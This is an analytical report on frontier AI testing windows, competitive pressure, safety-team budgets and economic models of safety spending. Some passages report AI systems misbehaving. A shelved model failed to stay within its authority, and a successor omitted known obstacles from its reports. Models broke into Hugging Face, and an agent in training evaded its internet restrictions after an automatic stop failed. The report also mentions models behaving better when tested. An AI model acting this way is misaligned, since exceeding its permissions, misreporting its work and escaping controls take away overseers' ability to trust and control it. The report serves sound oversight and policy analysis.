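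There is a reasonable case for iterative deployment. Millions of users try things that no test team would think of, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test may show some faults only in real use. If a model invents a refund rule, a travel agency can correct it and pay the customer back. But the case depends on the developer being able to undo the damage, and Robinson argues that it can't when the failures are most serious. He seems right, but we can't tell from his argument how many of the problems OpenAI finds after release are that serious.

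OpenAI responded that it was working with more external evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and it had recently done both.

Robinson and Leike are stronger witnesses than unnamed staff in one respect, because readers know what jobs they held. Robinson in particular would have seen how much time there was to write each report. Their accounts support the claim that OpenAI was in a hurry, but neither gives the length of a testing window in the quotes these articles use.

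### Models that developers held back

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations. Transformer reports that GPT-5.5 was almost as capable at cyberattacks, and that OpenAI released a version to everyone, relying on refusals and on vetting users who wanted riskier help. Anthropic therefore gave up sales while a rival sold a model with similar abilities.

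OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that warning people about a dangerous model was also very good marketing. He runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he isn't a neutral judge, but a company can gain from looking careful and important. Anthropic also still let some customers use the model. Limiting access probably cost it something, though less than withholding the model from everyone would have.

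OpenAI's clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September, the company said it had shelved the model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", its tendency to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI therefore held back an improvement that customers would have noticed, and it announced the decision one day before its annual developer conference.

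Hale (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that the model would probably be delayed. But Reporter.gr, relaying the Wall Street Journal's account in *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, says OpenAI decided not to release it and to work on the safety of future models instead. The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November, so customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer than planned. They already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old when OpenAI made the announcement, and this must have made the decision easier.

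It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI kept the same standard for release. According to the GPT-6.2 card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra and only slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't check this without comparable scores for all three.

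OpenAI has paused training twice. In the summer, it stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. The second pause came after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this was the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since it tightened security in August. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that an automatic stop failed and that staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, compared with OpenAI's own limit of 30 minutes.

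OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own system again. It abandoned the affected model. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say how long the pause would last. It also quotes Sydney von Arx, founder of the safety organisation Nightingale, who wondered whether the company would find the root cause or patch the hole and restart as fast as possible. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as other issues emerge.

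The pauses show that OpenAI will accept delay after an accident, but not that it gives testers more time, since the second pause stopped evaluations along with everything else. Anthropic's decision in November to put off training its next model is better evidence of restraint in that no accident prompted it.

### What would show that competition was the cause?

The best evidence that competition shortened testing would be a test plan dated before a rival's launch, compared with the testing actually done. Suppose a developer plans 14 days of outside testing, a rival unexpectedly releases a model on day 5, and the developer releases its own on day 8. The six lost days would suggest that competition was the cause, and messages between managers that named the rival would make the case much stronger. No frontier developer appears to have published such a plan. This comparison would also miss a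 company that plans only three days of testing because it expects rivals to launch at any moment.

For now, the direct evidence is what insiders have told journalists. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI wanted to speed up releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. They were in a position to know, and their explanation is what the race models would predict. But testers may not hear every reason for a launch date. There are also several other explanations for short windows:

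- **Better automated tests.** This explains part of the change. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company describes checking Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and simulating more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Apollo got through at least 30,000 runs in its three days. If automation were the whole story, though, evaluators would finish their work in the shorter time, and with Astra both Apollo and AISI said the time had limited what they could conclude.
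- **Smaller changes between versions.** A minor update should need less testing than a new generation. But OpenAI called Astra a significant step up in hacking ability, so this can't explain Apollo's three days. GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that a model with a small change in its version number can behave worse than its predecessor.
- **Lower assessed risk.** METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, which could justify a modest test. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework, yet it has the shortest precisely dated window in the table.
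- **Safeguards in place of slow studies.** OpenAI treated Astra as a high biological risk without waiting for further laboratory studies, which it said might change that conclusion. If a developer assumes the worst and protects the model accordingly, it can sensibly release before the slowest study ends. The safeguards then need thorough testing of their own.

Two other possible reasons for short testing windows are harder to check. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened access to them, which may have delayed the start of outside testing, so a short window could be partly a side effect of better security. Some of the hurry may also come from investors. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at valuations of trillions of dollars and needed ever better models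 to justify the price. A company with no close rival could feel that pressure too, though competitors surely make it worse.

Competition probably shortened some of OpenAI's testing in 2024 and 2025, when insiders said the work was scheduled around launch dates. The case is weaker for Astra because no insider has said publicly that a rival was the reason for the three days, though none of the innocent explanations fully accounts for them.

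### Windows before and after rivals' launches

The timing of events offers only limited evidence that competition shortened testing. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American developers with its R1 model in January 2025, and about five weeks later METR had one week with GPT-4.5. That sequence fits the theory, but the table has no earlier METR window for comparison, and by August METR had four weeks.

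*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and that OpenAI announced Astra's "Critical" rating within a few hours of the launch. OpenAI released Astra two days later. Apollo's three-day window therefore almost certainly opened before Anthropic's launch and was not caused by it. OpenAI may have expected the launch and planned around it, or may have chosen the date for other reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a staged release, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers over the following days, giving the company a little more time to catch problems before most people had access.

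GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in which a rival's launch did not lead a company to release its own model. OpenAI shelved it when the rival model Fable 5.1 had been on sale for almost four weeks and OpenAI was about to hold a developer event with no new flagship model to present.

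## How do safety and governance teams justify their budgets?

Safety and governance teams rarely bring in revenue, so they have to persuade others in the company to pay for their work. They argue that it prevents losses, attracts cautious customers, meets legal duties, makes repairs cheaper, helps with hiring, gives product teams useful tests and serves the company's mission. The evidence is strongest for harms that end in lawsuits, although the known costs of AI failures are still small compared with what the largest companies are worth.

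### Who has to be persuaded

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Most of the organisations acted on responsible AI only under outside pressure, such as bad press or new rules, and staff often did this work on top of their official jobs. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches and measurable targets. They depended on winning over product managers, but frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they had built, and people who raised concerns took a personal risk.

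Both studies describe companies before formal safety frameworks were common, but a safety team can still be very small if the company's leaders don't want a larger one. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that the safety team for Grok, xAI's chatbot, had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

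Surveys outside the frontier developers find plenty of demand for governance staff. For the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the software company Credo AI surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries. Of these, 77% said their organisations were working on AI governance, and only 1.5% expected to need no extra governance staff in the next year. However, both organisations benefit from this demand, because the association trains and certifies governance staff and Credo AI sells them software. Many respondents also work in the field, so they may be inclined to report a need for more staff.

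Vendors' figures for the return on governance spending are also hard to interpret, because companies that buy governance software may be larger, richer or better run than those that don't. A lower accident rate among buyers may therefore not be due to the software. A company could get better evidence by introducing a new review for half its products, chosen at random, and comparing the faults customers later report in each half.

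### Losses avoided

The simplest argument uses expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a team cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million loss from 4% to 2%, it saves $10 million a year on average. Real cases give some idea of the size of the losses but provide very little information about the two probabilities.

The Grok scandal is probably the most useful recent case. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026) reports that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, warned investors it could lose access to some markets and said this "has occurred in the past".

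In August, SpaceX set aside $354 million for lawsuits it expected to lose or settle (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). Grok's explicit images account for only part of this. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) also lists privacy and patent cases among the company's legal troubles. *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated summary, reports over $500 million from an earlier filing but links the whole sum to Grok.

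The reserve leaves out any loss that SpaceX considered unlikely or couldn't estimate. The European Commission had not finished its investigation by early December. The British regulator Ofcom was still deciding in October whether X, the social network that hosts Grok, had broken the law, according to The News' *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

A 20-person safety team would cost about $21 million a year, assuming $20,000 per person per week. If it had prevented a tenth of the $354 million, it would have paid for itself that year. But more staff might not have helped. Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails were removed or never built for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If that's right, a larger team would also have needed the authority to overrule the people who wanted an edgier product.

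Other AI companies have paid to settle claims or withdrawn products:

- **Character.AI.** In January 2026, the chatbot company, its founders and Google settled five lawsuits over harm to young people, including one brought by a mother whose son had died by suicide. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the terms were not available. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, so it also gave up some of its usage.
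- **Anthropic.** In 2025, the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about pirated books it had downloaded. Red-teaming the model wouldn't have prevented this, but a governance lawyer checking where the training data came from might have.
- **OpenAI.** Eight state attorneys general sued the company on the same day in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five new private lawsuits that week as well. Nobody yet knows what these cases will cost.

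The Meta settlement of August 2026 concerned Instagram and Facebook, not a chatbot or any other generative AI. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the states accused Meta of designing the platforms to drive compulsive use by young people, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting children's data. The settlement does cover the feed algorithm, and under-18s will be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised. If the court approves, Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years. Ten equal yearly payments totalling that amount would be worth about $13 billion today at a 5% discount rate.

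The $17 billion settlement shows that American states can obtain a very large sum over harm to children, and Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of the claims against OpenAI resemble those against Meta. But a safety team shouldn't use $17 billion as its estimate of what a faulty language model could cost.

Even large losses may not change a company's plans. Hong (2026) calculates in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement* that the settlement equals 1.17% of Meta's market value. SpaceX's $354 million loss is about 0.02% of the $1.75 trillion valuation expected for its share sale. An executive who thinks that moving faster will add 2% to the company's value could accept either loss.

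### Legal duties and the risk of knowing too much

Safety and governance teams can defend spending more easily when the law requires it, because they don't have to estimate the chance of an accident. If a company must complete a risk assessment before it can sell a product, it needs someone to write the assessment.

Settlements can create such duties too. Under its settlement, Meta would have to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, check users' ages and give an independent auditor wide access to information, all of which requires staff. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) argues that these requirements will change Meta's products more than the payment will.

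But a company can often formally meet a duty without reducing the danger. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, X has to assess the risks of its services. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had published mentioned Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X spent money on governance that didn't cover Grok, the part of the service that caused the scandal.

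Safety research can also become evidence against the company that paid for it. At Meta's trial, a former engineering director testified that internal research had found that young users had harmful experiences at rates well above those Meta disclosed. The states also confronted Instagram's head with an internal document showing that 1.8% of teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature he had publicly promoted. In the new lawsuits against OpenAI, the states cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face attack. They also cite its unfulfilled pledge to give safety research more compute, which they call part of a façade of safety.

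Avoiding tests, or not writing down the results, is a poor way to limit legal risk, because the same lawsuits accuse OpenAI of insufficient testing. Meta got into trouble largely because what it told the public differed from what its staff knew. A team that finds a fault, gets it fixed and records both dates leaves a much better record than a team whose warnings nobody acted on.

Governance staff can be useful fairly cheaply by checking their company's public safety claims before publication. Meta's settlement would bar it from making misleading statements about its safety features. According to the National Law Review, the states could then enforce that ban directly, without having to prove a separate breach of consumer law.

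### Sales to cautious customers

A bank or hospital may prefer a supplier that can show careful testing, so safety staff often claim some credit for sales. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-first company, looks like the best example. The Indian Express reports that the number of its customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months.

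We can't tell from this how many customers came because of safety, since Anthropic's models also became much more capable over the same period and demand for AI agents grew everywhere. A sales team could collect better evidence by recording which buyers asked for test results, which refused to sign without them, and which chose a rival after a bad answer. No frontier developer appears to have published such records.

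Safety training could plausibly benefit a provider through its fees. In Tsoy's model, the provider gains this way even though it bears none of the reputational harm when its model causes an accident.

Some customers want fewer restrictions, so a safety team that takes credit for attracting cautious customers should also count those its rules drove away. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the American military may use Claude was still unresolved in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the risks that the company described to investors in October.

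### Earlier repairs and shared tests

Before release, a developer can fix a fault while no customers depend on the model. After release, the developer may also have to deal with injured people, journalists and regulators while the fault continues to do harm. xAI added measures against sexualised images of real people in January 2026. Reuters found in February that Grok still produced them even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, and NBC News found in April that it was still generating sexualised images.

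Early repair isn't always cheaper, because it may delay a launch. OpenAI's customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer for a new Astra model after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. At the hypothetical $50 million a week in delayed revenue used earlier, that wait would cost $100 million to $350 million. The upper end is about as much as SpaceX's whole legal reserve. By contrast, a travel agency might correct an invented refund rule in an afternoon, after paying back a few customers. The argument for early repair is therefore strongest when the damage can't be undone or when a fix would require retraining the model.

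Many safety tests also measure something that customers pay for, so safety staff can offer them to product teams. Sharing tests lets a safety team build its software with product teams' money and gives product managers a reason to defend the safety team's budget.

The argument also applies to deployers. Tsoy assumes that a deployer's own safety data is more effective than its provider's, and writes the effective amount of data as *k* + (*n* + 1)^*ρ*, where *k* is the number of examples the deployer collects and *n* is the number the provider collects. If *ρ* is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, 10,000 examples from the provider are about as useful as 100 of the deployer's own. A travel agency that collects a few hundred real customer questions might learn more about its chatbot's refund advice than from the provider's much larger general test.

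The danger is that product managers end up choosing what gets tested. They have little use for a study of biological weapons, and they may want to train the model on the shared test to raise its score. After that, a high score is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave in new situations.

### Hiring, retention and the mission

Researchers who worry about AI may refuse to work for a careless company, or leave it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns. Mills reports that Kokotajlo has since been invited to speak to current employees at AI companies, and that he described "conflicted feelings" and continual internal discussion about whether they should stop. Jan Leike and David Robinson also criticised OpenAI's priorities when they resigned.

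Three well-known departures aren't enough to estimate how many people leave for this reason, or how many join because a company moves fast and pays well. A human resources department could learn more from exit interviews and the reasons candidates give for turning down offers. A visible safety team might also help recruitment while having little influence over releases, so better hiring wouldn't prove that the products were safer.

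Safety teams can also appeal to the company's mission, an argument that doesn't depend on profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Axios says must balance its shareholders' interests with developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its safety staff can therefore argue that testing is part of the company's purpose.

Investors may object to spending on safety and governance. Axios suggested that some would pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its legal form, and SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* expected a stock market listing to force Anthropic to choose between shareholders and its mission. Anthropic's prospectus led thezvi to conclude that the company is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and won't slow the pace of development on its own.

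Thezvi reports that Anthropic's founders will largely keep control through a special class of share, so outside shareholders may have little power to cut the safety budget. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to compute, but it had $131 billion on hand, so a manager there could hardly refuse a $1 million evaluation for lack of money. Chips, skilled people and time before a launch are harder to get, and the mission argument works only if the founders are willing to give those up.

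### Why successful prevention gets little credit

Everyone sees the delay a safety or governance team causes, but there is no record of a disaster that the delay may have prevented. The team also gets blamed for false alarms, such as when a monitor stops a customer's legitimate work.

A year without a serious accident is little evidence that a safety team is effective. Suppose a company would have a 10% chance of a serious accident each year without its safety team. An effective team halves this to 5%, and an ineffective one changes nothing. If a manager initially thinks the team is equally likely to be effective or ineffective, a year without an accident should raise the probability that it is effective from 50% to about 51%. Ten such years would raise it to only 63%.

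Managers may be tempted to cut a safety team's budget because years can pass before anything goes wrong. If closing an effective team leaves a 10% chance of an accident each year, there is still a 59% chance of no accident in five years. The manager will usually get credit for the savings and may have moved to another job before an accident happens.

### What a safety team can measure

Safety and governance teams can partly justify their budgets by recording events that happen much more often than disasters. The most useful measures are probably the number of serious faults the team found before release, the time taken to fix them, and the number of faults that somebody else found later.

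| Measure | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults found before release | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authority | A worse model gives the team more faults to find |
| Time to stop or fix a problem | OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop a run, against its own limit of 30 minutes | Staff may deal with the easy cases first |
| Faults missed | AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 in six hours | The number depends on how hard outsiders look |
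| Use of a safeguard | 1.8% of teenagers used "Take a Break" | High use wouldn't prove that it helps |

Speed alone is a poor target. X met the targets it had agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of suspect content, but according to The News, the regulator was still concerned about how X handled illegal hate and terrorist material.

For faults found before release, the team should decide in advance which ones count as serious and record what the company did about each. A fault that led to retraining or a delayed launch is better evidence of the team's value than twenty minor bugs. The team should also note whether anyone else would have caught the fault, since a product engineer might have noticed it a week later.

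Missed faults are harder to count, but two independent teams can estimate them. Suppose the company's red team finds 40 serious faults, an outside team finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The outside team found 10 of the 40 faults already known, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the faults, there are about 100 in total:

40 × 25 / 10 = 100

Together the teams found 55, so about 45 remain. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

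The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both teams try the same well-known attacks and 20 faults appear on both lists, the estimate falls to 50 faults, with only 5 still to be found. The company would look much safer only because the teams searched in similar ways. The company could reduce this problem by hiring an outside team with different skills and not showing it the first team's results.

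A team can also check whether its current tests would have caught failures that have already happened elsewhere. If they would have caught eight of the last ten known incidents, managers have a concrete result to discuss, and the two misses show where more money could help. The next failure may not resemble the last ten, however.

### What a profit-based budget leaves out

In most of these arguments, teams count only what the company itself gains or loses. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of damage and lawsuits would make the developer pay a tenth of it. A team that justifies its budget by profit would count the $100 million and leave out the other $900 million.

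The gap is probably widest for catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, lists several reasons why companies take too little care:

- A company can't pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond that point.
- Safety research has high initial costs, and rivals can benefit from the results without paying for them.
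- A major accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, but each company considers only its own share of that damage.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

A budget written for investors will have the same gap. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them. Nolan reports that Anthropic did mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The criticism is a little unfair to a document whose legal purpose is to inform investors, but it applies well to internal budgets. A safety team could list the harms to outsiders next to the expected savings and ask the board to decide on them separately.

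Safety spending justified by profit can also help protect against larger dangers. Much of what a team needs to deal with ordinary product faults is useful for both, including secure test environments, software that reads agents' logs, and staff who can respond at night. A monitor bought to stop an agent from deleting a customer's files might also detect an agent sabotaging research. If a company has already spent $6 million of its product budget on a test system, adding a dangerous-capability evaluation might cost only another $1 million.

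This works only if staff have time for the extra evaluation. A team that has to charge every hour to a product may have excellent tools but never use them to study a risk no customer asked about. Some tests, such as a trial with PhD biologists, also share very little with product work, so a company that wants one will usually have to pay for it without expecting to recover the cost.

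## How much should a developer spend?

The standard economic rule is to keep spending on safety until the next dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. To apply it, a developer needs to know how quickly the chance of failure falls as spending rises, and nobody has measured this for a frontier model.

Suppose a new product has a 10% chance of a failure that would cost $200 million, so the expected loss is $20 million. Suppose also that spending *z* million dollars on testing and on fixing what the tests find divides the probability by *z* + 1. The first $1 million halves the probability to 5% and saves $10 million on average. The second saves $3.3 million and the third $1.7 million. The fourth saves exactly the $1 million it costs, but each dollar saves less than the one before, so the best place to stop is partway through the fourth million.

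To find the exact point, add the spending to the expected loss that remains:

20/(*z* + 1) + *z*

This total is lowest when 20/(*z* + 1)² = 1, which gives *z* = √20 − 1, or about $3.5 million. The chance of failure is then 2.2%. Spending and remaining expected loss together come to $7.9 million, compared with $20 million without testing.

### The 37% limit

The curve in this example comes from information security. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a company should spend to protect data from attack. In the model, *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds without extra security, and *L* is the size of the loss multiplied by the probability of an attack. The expected loss without extra security is *vL*. Spending *z* lowers the probability of success from *v* to *S*, and the company chooses *z* to maximise (*v* − *S*)*L* − *z*.

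Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves:

- *S* = *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β*
- *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1)

Here *α* and *β* measure how much protection the money buys. For both families, the best spending is always less than 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%. The example uses the first family with *α* and *β* equal to 1. When *β* is 1, the best spending is at most 25% of the expected loss. The company reaches that limit when the expected loss is $4 million and the best spending is $1 million. At an expected loss of $20 million, the best spending is 17%. A company that used 37% as a target would therefore overspend.

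Mathematicians later extended the limit to many other curves, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016). But it doesn't hold for every curve. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a curve that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but puts the best level of spending close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition allowed Willemson to bring that close to 100%.

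This can happen when a company can buy complete protection. If $19 million removes a $20 million expected loss entirely, and each million removes an equal part of it, then each million spent cuts the expected loss by about $1.05 million, so the company should spend all $19 million, or 95% of the expected loss. AI developers have a somewhat similar option, because they can remove the risk of releasing a model by not releasing it.

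In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples from the second family, with *L* at $400,000, extra security is worth buying only if the initial chance of a successful attack is between roughly 10% and 70%. Below that range there is little to gain, and above it protection costs too much. A developer whose safeguards fail against almost every attacker might similarly do better to restrict access to the model than to pay for slightly better safeguards.

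These curves may suit ordinary AI errors. Tsoy notes that the deployer model's formula for accident costs, which comes from research on how AI systems learn from data, is mathematically the same as Gordon and Loeb's first family. However, Gordon and Loeb, like Tsoy, exclude catastrophic losses. Willemson sees no reason to assume that either family describes any real security problem.

### What changes when the company doesn't bear the whole loss

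If the company in the example bears only a quarter of the loss, its own expected loss is $5 million, and the best amount for it to spend falls from $3.5 million to about $1.2 million (√5 − 1). The chance of failure then doubles from 2.2% to 4.5%.

Delay further reduces how much a developer should spend. If each $1 million of testing also causes $2 million of delay costs, it has to save at least $3 million to be worthwhile.

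| | Company bears the whole loss | Company bears a quarter of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No delay costs | Spends $3.5 million; 2.2% chance of failure | Spends $1.2 million; 4.5% |
| $2 million of delay costs per $1 million of testing | Spends $1.6 million; 3.9% | Spends $0.3 million; 7.7% |

A company that faces the same delay costs and bears only a tenth of the loss should spend nothing if it cares only about profit. Even its first dollar of testing would save it $2 and cost it $3.

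Part of the delay cost is sales lost to a rival. The company loses that money, but society doesn't, because the customers still get a product. The best amount of spending for society is therefore between $1.6 million and $3.5 million, depending on how much of the delay cost comes from these lost sales.

Gordon and Loeb also assume that a company already has some security in place, so even a small extra sum helps. A developer may first have to build an evaluation suite, which cost $6 million in the earlier example. If no testing is possible without it, a company that bears the whole loss should still build the suite, because its total cost falls from $20 million to $13.9 million, including the suite. It would spend $9.5 million in all, or 47% of the expected loss, well above the 37% limit.

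A company that bears a quarter of the loss would gain only about $1.5 million from testing, before paying for the suite, so it wouldn't build one for a single release. If six similar releases could share the suite, the cost would fall to $1 million each and testing would be worthwhile. Shared tests may therefore matter most to companies that bear little of the harm they cause.

### Jones's estimate for society

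*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the marginal rule to a whole country. Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita.

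In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives at the end of a fixed period. If *s* is the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk, then

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

- *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- *δ* is the probability of extinction.
- *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption.

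With cautious values of 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *V*, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the best share is about 1.8% of GDP.

Jones then solves a fuller version in which *η* depends on how much people have already spent. The baseline assumes a 1% risk over ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. It also assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This is much higher than 1.8% mainly because *η* is 0.275 instead of 0.01.

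| Change from the baseline | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

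More effective safety spending can mean a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, society can reduce the danger further, and for less money, than if spending were less effective.

The best amount to spend can also be zero. If the risk is 0.1% and the other inputs stay at their baseline values, even the first dollar would cost more than it saves. Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%. When Jones raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of zeros fell to 13%.

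These estimates depend heavily on how effective the spending is, and there are no data on that. Jones has acknowledged that he can't give the exact right number (Gilson 2026). The general conclusion that governments should spend more is better supported. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also conclude from standard cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the interests of distant generations.

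### Why a company can't use Jones's percentage

Jones's percentages are shares of a country's income, so a developer can't read 8.1% of GDP as 8.1% of its own budget. The United States has about 340 million people and GDP of around $85,000 per person, so 1% of its GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. That is more than eight times Anthropic's total operating costs at the rate of the first half of 2026.

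The losses differ even more. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million people are worth $3,400 trillion. A developer valued at $2 trillion that lost everything in the same catastrophe would bear less than a thousandth of that loss. If it applied the marginal rule only to its own profit, it would ignore nearly all of the benefit that Jones counts.

Jones's total could also cover things no developer would buy, such as vaccine factories or government laboratories. The model assumes that AI development goes ahead, so it doesn't show whether waiting would be cheaper for a company than spending. It also leaves out rivals, whose AI systems would still be dangerous if one developer made its own safe. Jones recognises that AI companies impose huge costs on others and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

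### Proposals for a fixed share

A fixed share of the budget is simpler because nobody has to estimate a risk curve. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues urged large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They argued that safety should get funding comparable to capability work, and they didn't derive that figure from an estimate of expected loss.

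More recently, the forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that developers commit to using 25% of their compute for safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score, and GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The share would keep rising as models improved.

Both proposals would require a large increase at Anthropic, where about 6% of research compute went to safety in July's sample week. Anthropic would have to move 19% of its research compute from capability work to safety to reach 25%, and 27% to reach a third. To reach 25% without cutting capability work, it would need about five times as much safety compute and a quarter more research compute in total.

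The proposals also measure spending against different totals. A research budget includes salaries, but a share of compute doesn't. ptd's headline figure could mean a quarter of all compute or of research compute. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, a quarter of research compute would have been about 17% of all compute.

The source of the extra compute also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that can take it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models. If reaching the end of the takeoff period would improve customer services enough, the regulator should take compute only from customers. Otherwise, it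 should take compute from capability research as well.

In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety early in the takeoff cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. They depend on safety research working as it does in Gan's race model.

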